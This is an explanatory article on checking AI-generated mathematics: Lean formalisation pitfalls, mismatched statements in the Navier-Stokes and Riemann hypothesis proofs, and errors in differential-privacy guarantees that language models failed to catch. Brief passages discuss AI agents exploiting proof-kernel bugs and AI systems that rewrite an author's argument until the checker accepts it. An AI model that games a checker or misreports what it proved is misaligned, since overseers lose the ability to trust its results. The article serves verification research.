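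Before that, OpenAI's staff had used ChatGPT to help verify the model's work, and for some problems they had chosen the best of several attempts. The judgement on problem 2 stood until people outside the company overturned it. These critics had an advantage that referees of new results lack, because the organizers had already solved the problems and could compare the model's argument with a proof they trusted.

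For the second round, the organizers themselves ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups, and paid experts to grade the answers. The organizers considered human referees essential because AI can take unconventional routes to a solution and invent things along the way, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". This matters for the larger releases because journal referees normally work unpaid.

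Nature reported that Williams was also surprised by what she called an "egregious" lack of citations. Several models had solved one problem by adapting the way people had solved a similar one. Steve Miller (2026) made the same complaint about OpenAI's August results in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*. The three reports on chapter 5 likewise judged the proofs favourably, but recommended separating the new constructions more clearly from the established tools behind them.

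A missing citation makes a proof slower to check, because a referee who knows that an argument adapts an earlier one can go straight to the places where the two differ. It doesn't make the proof wrong, so the referee should report credit and correctness separately.

### Checks of the October manuscripts

The October release was far larger, and public checking has covered only a small part of it. The three withdrawals and fourteen repairs came within days, but in November *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) described mathematicians around the world as still trying to digest the rest.

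In the program OSVerify, one AI agent breaks a proof into pieces and proposes possible errors, and another judges whether each error is real and how serious it is. Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

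The eleven-out-of-eleven figure comes from papers on prominent problems rather than a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate for the whole release. It also doesn't contradict the August audit, which checked whether errors had overturned the principal results. A paper can contain a wrong step and still reach a true conclusion that a better argument supports.

A repaired proof needs checking too. Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof that two ways of constructing a basis (a set of building blocks for an algebraic object) produce the same basis. OSVerify found a major error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further AI reviews then found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated the repaired proof.

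OSVerify's developers tested it on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of them invalid, using a deliberately weak model, gpt-oss-120b. They set it to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. Under that limit it caught 58% of the invalid ones, compared with 36% for a vote among 16 ordinary AI reviews. Further training of the agent that judges errors raised the figure to 62%. Stronger models should do better, but a clean report from such a program does not prove that a solution is correct. The program is more useful for giving a human referee a short list of steps to examine, and producing that list takes only one to five hours of running time per paper.

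Other readers have studied the release without trying to certify it. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 families of results for new methods that others could reuse. Comparison with the sources led to corrections of some statements, hypotheses and counts, but Xie did not verify the proofs. This work still helps referees, who can start from a description of the main idea instead of reconstructing it from the full text.

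Referees are scarce, so it makes sense to begin with papers that others depend on. Leech and colleagues report that four other October papers cite the 199-page result that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. That bound no longer depends on the October paper alone, because on 20 November Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Referees can now do more good elsewhere, for instance by checking the two October results used in the proof about equations with solutions in fractions.

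## What must people still check when a computer accepts the proof?

Mathematicians who use Lean vouched for the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release, though no referee has read all 17 million lines. They had good reason to, but "checked in Lean" means much less for some other results. The difference lies mostly in the statement the computer checked, which a person still has to read.

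### What the kernel certifies

A small program called the kernel checks the steps of a Lean proof. It certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, but it doesn't compare that statement with the paper, so people must check that the two match. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three axioms, which let a proof treat logically equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and merge equivalent objects into a single object.

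The kernel is software too, and AI agents have become good at finding bugs in it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's developers added four more kernels after a series of such discoveries in summer 2026. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in all the others, so a proof that passes several is very safe. Breitner (2026), who wrote con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof, as some people feared, unless someone had asked it to. A more realistic worry is that the formal statement doesn't match what the proof's author claims to have proved.

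### When the wrong statement is true

Kevin Buzzard gives a tiny example of a mismatch in a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone wants to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, and writes:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake, because no proof would pass. A mistranslation that is true is more dangerous, because a proof of it can pass without anyone noticing the mistake.

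Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, invent a case of that kind. An author claims that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and the AI translator reads "odd" as "prime":

```
author's claim:   ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m : ℕ, n < m ∧ Odd m
translation:      ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m : ℕ, n < m ∧ Prime m
```

Both lines mean that for every n, some larger m has the property. The first can be proved by taking m = 2n + 1. The second is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean will accept a proof of it without any sign that the author meant a different claim. The mistake is harmless here because every prime above 2 is odd, so the author's claim follows. If the translator had instead written "odd" where the author meant "prime", a one-line proof about odd numbers would have passed for a proof of Euclid's theorem.

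Lean's default values can hide a mismatch even when every word looks right. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so where mathematicians would call the result undefined, the library supplies a conventional value. For example, `sInf` gives the least element of a set of natural numbers, and for the empty set it gives 0. Bastounis and colleagues use this in an example that amounts to the following:

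```
def k : ℕ := sInf {n | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
def r : ℚ := 1 / (k + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1
```

The first line defines k as the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every n equals n + 0. Since the set of such numbers is empty, Lean sets k to the default value 0 and r to 1. The theorem then becomes 4 = 4, which Lean accepts. A reader who knows about the default can ask for a separate proof that the set is not empty, and here that proof would fail.

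### Harder than the halting problem

One line is enough to show that k doesn't exist in this example, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that no general method can settle all questions of this kind. Their result builds on the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

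One example uses a list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a variable n and at least nine others. An author picks a polynomial p from the list and defines k as the least n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. A faithful translator has to know whether such an n exists before translating anything about k.

For a single n, a computer can search for a solution, but the search never ends if there is none. A hypothetical machine that could solve the halting problem could settle n = 0, then n = 1, and so on, but if every n had a solution, it would go on forever without establishing that k doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method using such a machine can settle whether k exists for every polynomial. They then add alternating "for every" and "there is" conditions to the definition of k, which produces harder and harder questions with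 no upper limit on difficulty.

The theorem rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is always right. A translator could still sometimes return "undecided", or require a proof that k exists before it continues. The theorem has no bearing on whether a particular translation is faithful, just as Turing's result doesn't stop programmers from proving that a particular program stops. Bastounis and colleagues use the word "ambiguity", which is slightly misleading because the author's sentence has only one meaning and the doubt is about whether the number exists.

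Eigner and colleagues treat the result as a reason to keep a person involved in checking. This reason is weak for the undecidable cases, since people have no method that always works either. A better reason is that the author knows what they meant.

### The Navier–Stokes formalisation

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in a real formalisation, the Lean code for OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. These mismatches have nothing to do with undecidability. The theorem is that a solution can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite in finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published a written paper and a repository that it described as formalising the paper's results.

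Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an operation that undoes a certain derivative of a function F. The lemma bounds the result's derivatives up to order m, using bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m+4. The closest theorem in the Lean code is strictly weaker because it needs bounds up to order m+5. If m is 2, for example, the paper's lemma gives a useful bound for a function whose first six derivatives are moderate but whose seventh is very large, while the Lean theorem does not.

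The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both arguments split F into waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid, and add up a bound for every wave. If m+4 derivatives are bounded, the waves shrink like 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives removes m of those powers and undoing the derivative removes one more, which leaves 1/|k|³. The sum is finite whenever the exponent is above 2, so the written estimate appears to be correct. The Lean code relies on a general result that leaves an exponent of 4, which requires one more derivative.

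A second mismatch is in a bound on the fluid's pressure, where the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different argument. Both mismatches are in intermediate results, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem with its own versions of those results, so the theorem doesn't need the paper's sharper estimate. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and Hales (2026) lists it among formalised theorems in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The written proof may well be right too, but the Lean check can't confirm that because it covered a different argument.

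A simpler experiment shows how a correct Lean proof can accompany a wrong written proof. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-6 to translate into Lean their written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted.

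The Lean proof was enough for anyone who only wanted to know whether the inequality holds, but it would have misled an author who wanted to know whether their own argument worked. We should expect such results when an AI system keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, because this process rewards repairing or replacing the author's argument as much as translating it. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), which discusses the same case, points out that comparing whole arguments is also much harder than comparing two statements.

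AI can help with the comparison. ChatGPT-6 took about three minutes to describe each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches, although the prompts specified which lemma or bound to look at. Bastounis and colleagues say that confirming such findings by hand is delicate and very time-consuming.

### Twenty-six textbooks

Translating a whole book is harder than proving one theorem in Lean, because every definition and every statement has to keep its meaning. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its Atlas project had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). Bastounis and colleagues quote several members of the Lean community who looked at the results soon afterwards.

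Meta's paper reported that its system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy examined that book, couldn't find a single formalised statement without a fatal error, and put the true figure at 0%. The project also reported proving about 60% of an algebraic geometry text. Brian Nugent looked at that text and found that the proved results seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib, the large library of mathematics people have built for Lean, and that the system had failed on everything else.

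These comments are about individual books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26. They are still serious, because the project had tried to check that its translations were faithful. It relied mainly on other AI systems to do this, and they evidently missed the errors. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) points out that many such projects set out to test what models can do, rather than to build a library that others can use.

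A mistranslated definition in a library does more harm than one in a single proof, since later theorems can depend on it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), by Avigad, Buzzard and other prominent Lean users, supports formalising mathematics on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### What to check by hand

People must first find the final theorem in the Lean code and compare it with the paper's main theorem. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the file proved more than that, but someone who saw only that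 the paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume it did.

The reader then has to follow every definition that the theorem uses, and every definition inside those, down to ones that other people have already checked. This is usually quick for topics that Mathlib covers, but it can be a serious project for others. In November 2026 a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Buzzard argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is decent evidence, since a wrong entry in the list would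 probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem weaker.

People must also check which axioms a theorem depends on, which the command `#print axioms` lists. Any axiom beyond the standard three needs an explanation, since an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom. The list also shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a step without proof, which people use for unfinished parts of long proofs. It's worth searching the text for `sorry` too, though a match isn't always a problem. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that some repositories include a separate file of statements with deliberate placeholders, so that a program can compare those statements with the finished theorems.

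Another test is to remove a hypothesis and run the proof again. In Fermat's Last Theorem, the condition that n is at least 3 is essential, because 3² + 4² = 5². If a Lean proof still passed without that condition, something would be wrong with the statement. When other proofs pass without a hypothesis, it may just be unnecessary. If the proof fails, it depends on the hypothesis, but the hypothesis could still be the wrong one.

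A proof checker such as Lean can accept a theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every natural number below 0 equals 7, because no natural number is below 0. A reader should look for at least one example that satisfies all the hypotheses together.

Finally, someone other than the author should compile the code, preferably in a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the machine. This can require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

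### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about as favourable a case as one could hope for. Alpöge released it as 175,187 Lean files, with no readable paper. The statement takes up two lines in Mathlib, and in slightly simplified notation it reads:

```
∀ s : ℂ, zeta s = 0 → s is not −2, −4, −6, … → s ≠ 1 → Re s = 1/2
```

Here Re s is the real part of s, and −2, −4, −6 and so on are the "trivial" zeros that the hypothesis leaves out. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean has to assign it some default value there, so the condition s ≠ 1 keeps that value out of the theorem.

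Any number theorist can compare this with the textbook version. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the underlying definition of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted either to suit Alpöge's argument.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November, using four criteria that Buzzard had set out nine days earlier: the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and dozens of people compiled the code. To check that the code proved the right statement, the community wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem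 exactly matched the statement in that file. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published one set of checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files that came with it were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed a definition in them. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one construction in it. The current version of con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes.

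Sutherland's figures also help explain why a short statement makes such a long proof checkable. Alpöge's release contains five main theorems, including a generalised form of the hypothesis. Their statements depend on 51,692 declarations, nearly all from Lean and Mathlib, while the full proof uses 1,468,418. The other 1.4 million or so can affect whether the proof passes, but they can't change what the theorems mean. If Claude gave some intermediate object a misleading name or a silly default value, the kernel would still accept only what follows from that definition. People therefore need to read the statement and trust the Mathlib definitions behind it, which many others have already used and examined, but they can leave the rest to the kernel.

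Anthropic divided the work the same way for Fermat's Last Theorem. People wrote the statement of the theorem, which is one line of Lean, and Claude wrote everything else.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It had about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The theorem statements were identical, so nobody had to check again what they meant. By the next day the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had confirmed the new version with six proof-checking kernels. The run took five hours (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

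Understanding the argument will take much longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's statement that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has used several AI systems to draft a 265-page guide for the zeta function alone. The draft of 22 November reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it leaves unproved. Once Rubinstein has proved these, referees will still need to check the guide, because the kernel has checked only the Lean proof.

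## How can a claimed privacy guarantee be false?

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in two lines of Lean, and any number theorist can tell whether those lines are correct. A privacy guarantee is also a theorem, but it is about an algorithm that handles people's data, so a checker has more to compare, including the amount of noise, the order of the steps and what counts as one person. If one of these is wrong, the algorithm still runs without any visible error. Its results may even look better, because many of these mistakes make it add too little noise.

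Most people who rely on privacy guarantees can't check them. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody in a database can be re-identified. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) describes several "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice.

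### What the guarantee promises

Differential privacy compares what an algorithm M does on two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ by one person's record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

```
Pr[M(D) in O]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in O] + δ
```

When δ is 0, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it. Someone who sees the output therefore can't learn much about whether that person was in the data.

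A positive δ allows exceptions to the guarantee, so δ has to be very small. Suppose an algorithm picks one record at random from 10,000 and publishes it in full. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, yet it exposes somebody every time it runs.

"Neighbouring" has two common meanings. Under the add/remove definition, D′ has one record more or fewer than D. Under the replacement definition, the two datasets are the same size and one record has different contents. A guarantee that holds under one definition can fail under the other at the same ε, so a checker needs to know which definition the paper uses.

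### A noisy count

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise z with a probability density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where the scale b is the average size of the noise. For a quantity with sensitivity Δ, a scale of Δ/ε gives ε-differential privacy.

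To see why, suppose the true count is 100 without a certain patient and 101 with them. The density at a published value y is proportional to e^(−|y−100|/b) without the patient and e^(−|y−101|/b) with them. The distances from y to 100 and to 101 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^(1/b). With b = 1/ε, that factor is e^ε, as the guarantee requires.

If the hospital adds half as much noise, b is 1/(2ε) and the factor becomes e^(2ε). At ε = 1, the permitted ratio rises from about 2.7 to about 7.4. An observer who was 50% sure that the patient was in the count could become up to 73% sure with the correct noise, and up to 88% sure with half of it. The published count would also be more accurate, with an average error of 0.5 instead of 1. An AI system that keeps adjusting an algorithm to make it more accurate could easily introduce a mistake like this, and people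 couldn't detect it from the accuracy figures.

The choice of neighbours matters once the hospital publishes several counts, such as one for each age band. Removing a patient changes one count by 1. Replacing a 30-year-old with a 60-year-old lowers one count and raises another, for a total change of 2. Adding noise of scale 1/ε to every count therefore gives a guarantee of ε under the add/remove definition, but a weaker guarantee of 2ε under replacement.

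### Several releases, several records

Privacy losses add up when the hospital publishes more than one statistic about the same patients, which is called composition. If it publishes two, with separate noise and budgets of ε₁ and ε₂, the ratios multiply and the total is ε₁ + ε₂. In parallel composition, each statistic covers a different group of patients, with no overlap. Adding or removing someone then affects only one release, so the total is the largest ε rather than the sum.

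If an algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy for one record, it satisfies kε-differential privacy for a group of k records, because changing k records amounts to changing one record k times. This property, called group privacy, often matters for a single person, who may have several records. Suppose the hospital counts visits instead of patients, and someone came five times. Noise of scale 1/ε protects each visit at ε but the patient only at 5ε. At ε = 1, the ratio of output probabilities for the patient can reach e⁵, or about 148. Any δ grows faster than ε, by a factor of 1 + e + e² + e³ + e⁴, or about 86.

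The usual remedy is to cap the number of records per person and scale the noise to that cap. Raising the cap keeps more data but requires more noise. Using the data to choose the cap can leak information unless that step is also private.

*Differentially Private Quantiles with Smaller Error* (2025) spells out this accounting for an algorithm that publishes quantiles, such as the median. The algorithm has two components, with privacy budgets ε₁ and ε₂. Removing a record can affect the second component twice, so the add/remove guarantee is ε₁ + 2ε₂. The replacement guarantee is 2ε₁ + 3ε₂. If both budgets are 0.5, the same algorithm with the same noise has a guarantee of 1.5 under add/remove and 2.5 under replacement.

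### Where the proofs go wrong

A privacy guarantee can be false if the code uses the wrong sensitivity, because the noise depends on it. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), an audit of privacy software, reports wrong sensitivities in two libraries, Diffprivlib and Private-PGM. In Private-PGM, the code subtracts one error measure from another. Each can shift by up to 2 when one person's data changes, and they can shift in opposite directions, so the difference can change by up to 4. The code used a smaller value. A programmer could easily make this mistake by assuming that the subtraction cancels some of the change.

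A privacy guarantee can also be false because its noise scale was borrowed from a different mechanism. Suppose a survey publishes only its most popular answer. A standard method, report noisy max, adds Laplace noise to each answer's score and publishes the answer with the highest noisy score. If each score has sensitivity Δ, the noise generally needs a scale of 2Δ/ε, because a change in one person's data can lower the leader's score by Δ and raise the runner-up's by Δ, changing the gap by 2Δ. Using the Laplace mechanism's scale of Δ/ε would then guarantee only 2ε-differential privacy, not the ε claimed. Plain counts under the add/remove definition are an exception. Adding or removing a person can't lower one count while raising another, so Δ/ε is enough. A checker has to find out which case applies before objecting to the smaller scale.

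Budget errors are mistakes in adding up the privacy loss from several mechanisms. The audit found one in the MOSTLY AI engine, which generates synthetic data. Its code for numeric columns runs one private mechanism to estimate a column's bounds and another to find values that aren't rare, and each uses the same amount of budget on the same column. Counting that amount only once gives half the budget actually used. The engine also chose which branch of its code to run based on raw data. One check, for example, tested whether any length in the data differed from 1. A single person's data can change the result of such a check, and noise added later doesn't hide which branch ran.

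Some errors are in the mathematics. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2026) identifies one in the proof of a theorem that Ji and Li published in 2024. The usual way to analyse privacy loss is to take one output produced from the real dataset and ask how likely that output would have been on a neighbouring dataset. Only the run on the real dataset involves randomness. Ji and Li's proof instead compared the noise in two separate runs and showed that the two noise directions were probably close to perpendicular. That is true of random directions in high dimensions, but it is the wrong comparison. The error leaves their guarantee without a valid proof, but it does not show that the guarantee is false.

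### A proof about a slightly different algorithm

A claimed guarantee can also be false because its proof, though sound, is about a different algorithm from the one people run. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that this has happened with DP-SGD, the standard method for training AI models privately. In each round, DP-SGD picks a random batch of training records and calculates how each one would change the model. It then limits the size of each change, adds up the changes, and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the total. Many papers prove their guarantee for this noisy total, but the software divides it by the actual or expected batch size before updating the model.

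Dividing by the expected batch size can reveal whether a record is present, because that size depends on the size of the dataset, and neighbouring datasets have different sizes under the add/remove definition. Dividing by a fixed, public number would be harmless, because anyone who saw the total could do it themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 records and every round uses all of them. Adding one more makes the noise in the final update about 0.1% smaller. No one could notice that in a single number, but with 50 million model parameters, an observer who knows everything except whether that one record is present could measure the spread of the noise to within roughly 0.01% and so tell the two datasets apart.

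Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee does get weaker as the number of parameters grows. They describe privacy as a guessing game in which an adversary tries to tell whether a person was in the training data. In some cases, an adversary who misses half of the people who were in the data wrongly identifies fewer than 20% of those who weren't. Under the published guarantee, that figure should have been above 40%. The mismatch also occurs in software, since Meta's Opacus library has used several versions of the division.

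How much this matters in practice depends on whether the dataset's size is secret. If a developer fixes the number in advance and publishes it, dividing by it reveals nothing new. The developer then has to state in the guarantee that the size is public, because the guarantee no longer hides whether the dataset had 1,000 or 1,001 records.

### Can language models spot a false guarantee?

The best direct test is *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, April 2026), a set of 713 yes-or-no questions about whether an algorithm satisfies a stated privacy guarantee.

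Of these, 588 questions cover six textbook mechanisms, with 98 on each. The questions come in pairs that differ only in the amount of noise. One version uses the correct noise scale. The other uses half of it, so its algorithm provides 2ε where the question claims ε, as with the hospital's count. A model can't get both right just by recognising the mechanism's name.

The other 125 questions are about algorithms from the research literature, on 18 topics. The team took guarantees from published papers and made false versions of them, usually by changing one step in the algorithm, one assumption, or the strength of the claim. From one true guarantee for a method that trains a model by minimising a noisy objective, they made three false ones. One halved a term in the objective, another dropped the requirement that the set of allowed solutions be convex, and the last claimed ε/2 in place of ε.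 Some of the false guarantees are mistakes the team found in the literature. In all, 42 of the 125 are true and 83 are false.

The team tested eleven models five times each, without tools: GPT-5 at its highest and lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, two versions of Qwen3-30B, and Goedel-Prover-V2, a model built for formal proofs. The table shows four of them. The F1 score combines the share of true guarantees that a model approves with the share of its approvals that are correct. A model that approved everything would score 0.503. The share of false guarantees approved is an estimate from the published scores.

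| Model | Textbook questions right | Research: true guarantees approved | Research: false guarantees approved | Research: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (highest setting) | 99.5% | 77% | about 15% | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.3% | 81% | about 18% | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.1% | 58% | about 15% | 0.614 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.8% | 46% | about 22% | 0.487 |

GPT-5 at its highest setting answered nearly all the textbook questions correctly. On average, the eleven models got 97% of the questions on the Laplace mechanism right but only 57% of those on report noisy max, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the models used the Laplace mechanism's noise scale for report noisy max, so they approved both versions. The models could evidently calculate sensitivity, because the underlying functions were the same for every mechanism.

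On research algorithms, even the two best models approved about one in six false guarantees. They also rejected about a fifth of the true ones, which could be the bigger problem for a journal. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted guarantees are false (an invented figure, much lower than the benchmark's two-thirds). At GPT-5's error rates, a model would reject about 26 of the 100, but only about four of those would be false, and it would approve about one false guarantee. The rejections would still be useful if an expert checked them, but an editor shouldn't assume that a rejected guarantee is false.

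GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well when the team rewrote the true research guarantees with new notation and a different layout, so memorised wording doesn't explain the scores. On 18 of the hardest questions, the four model configurations the team tried improved most when the prompt included the relevant theorem. An author who asks a model to check a privacy proof should therefore probably paste in the exact theorems the proof relies on.

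These models are all out of date, and current ones would probably do better, especially with tools. For instance, a model that can run code could test a suspicious sensitivity on small examples. The mistakes are still worth studying because human referees make them too.

### Groups 1 and 3

Both of the best models failed in all five attempts at one question about parallel composition. In the question, groups X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on together cover the dataset, and a separate private algorithm runs on each group. The models had to decide whether the ε of the combined release equals the largest individual ε. It would if no two groups overlapped, but the question guarantees this only for consecutive groups, such as X₁ and X₂ or X₂ and X₃.

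X₁ and X₃ can still share people. Suppose Ana is in both and each algorithm has ε = 1. Her data affects two releases, each of which can change the odds by a factor of 2.7, so together they can change them by a factor of 7.4. Her correct total is ε₁ + ε₃ = 2, while the maximum is 1. The condition also holds if every odd-numbered group contains the whole dataset and every even-numbered group is empty. With ten groups, each person's data then affects five releases.

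GPT-5's answer treated the groups as fully disjoint and gave a correct proof for that case. The models' mistake is partly understandable, because the question also calls the groups a "partition", which normally rules out overlap. But a good referee would have noticed that the stated condition was weaker than the word implies and asked the author which they meant.

### An assumption that the question left out

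Another question concerns a common way to train a model privately. The algorithm finds the setting w* that minimises a cost function F, then publishes w* plus noise. The noise has to be scaled to how far w* can move when one record changes. But the question gives only the sensitivity of F, which is how much the cost can change, and sets the noise from that.

A small change in a loss function can greatly change which setting minimizes it. Suppose the setting w ranges from 0 to 100, and the loss is 0.001w without Ana's record and −0.001w with it. Adding her record changes the loss by at most 0.2 at any setting, but it moves the best setting from 0 to 100. Noise scaled to 0.2 would do almost nothing to hide that change.

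Some models assumed that the given number was the sensitivity of w*. In one response to a close variant of this question, GPT-5 pointed out that no guarantee would follow if the number referred only to the cost. It then took the number to be the sensitivity of w*, which it called "the usual interpretation", and approved the guarantee. Similarly, in SoundnessBench, GPT-5.4 pointed out the flaw in the speech-processing plan but still approved it.

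The team also gave newer models five attempts each at the question. Gemini 3 Pro was never right, GPT-5.4 was right once, GPT-5.5 twice, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 three times each. Five attempts are too few to rank the models, but the results show no sign that newer ones had stopped supplying the missing assumption.

A model's habit of filling in missing details is helpful in ordinary conversation, where people leave out what is obvious. But in a privacy proof, the missing detail may be what makes the proof difficult. A reviewer can catch such gaps by asking the model to list every assumption its argument uses and to quote the sentence in the paper that states each one. Any assumption without a quotation needs checking.

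### When the answer key may be wrong

Question 76 is about publishing an average. The algorithm limits each value to between −C and C, adds the values up, and divides by the number of records n. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2C/ε to the sum and 2/ε to the count. Under the add/remove definition, one person changes the sum by at most C and the count by 1, so the privacy loss is ε/2 for each and ε in total.

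The team then changed the sum to stop at record n − 1, which leaves out the last record. They marked the guarantee as false because the change "can double the sensitivity". GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the same label in only one of five attempts.

The label looks wrong if the records form an ordered list. The sum leaves out the last record. If anyone but the last person leaves, the sum loses only that person's value, which is at most C in size. If the last person leaves, the record before theirs becomes the last one and drops out of the sum, which again changes by at most C. The sensitivity is still C, so the guarantee holds. It also holds if a person's record is replaced instead of removed. The sum can then change by 2C, which uses the full ε, but the count doesn't change and uses none of it.

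The label could be right if the other records could also change order when a person is removed. With C = 1, the sum could then go from 1 + 1 = 2 (leaving out −1) to −1 (leaving out 1). The proof would fail because the sum would change by 3C. But reordering isn't part of the question.

In their derivations, the models treated the sum as covering all n records, so they seem to have reached the right answer by misreading the question. One doubtful label out of 125 barely affects the scores, but it's a good reason to ask any checker, human or AI, for a derivation or a counterexample along with the verdict.

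### Privacy proofs that AI has written

Researchers already publish privacy theorems whose first proofs came from AI. *Polynomial-Time Differentially Private Synthetic Graph Release with Nearly-Linear Additive Error* (2026) is about publishing an artificial network that resembles a real one without exposing the people in it. According to its disclosure, several groups independently used AI systems to prove the main privacy theorems. An early, more complicated proof used GPT-5.5, and simpler ones from early July 2026 used GPT-5.6 and Claude 4.6. The authors then checked, simplified and rewrote the algorithms and proofs, and used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to refine them and produce a Lean version.

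As with any Lean proof, people have to read the definitions in the statement, especially the definition of neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. For a social network, "one record" could mean one friendship or one person with all their friendships. If the guarantee is ε for each friendship, someone with 200 friends gets only a 200ε guarantee, which is practically no protection.

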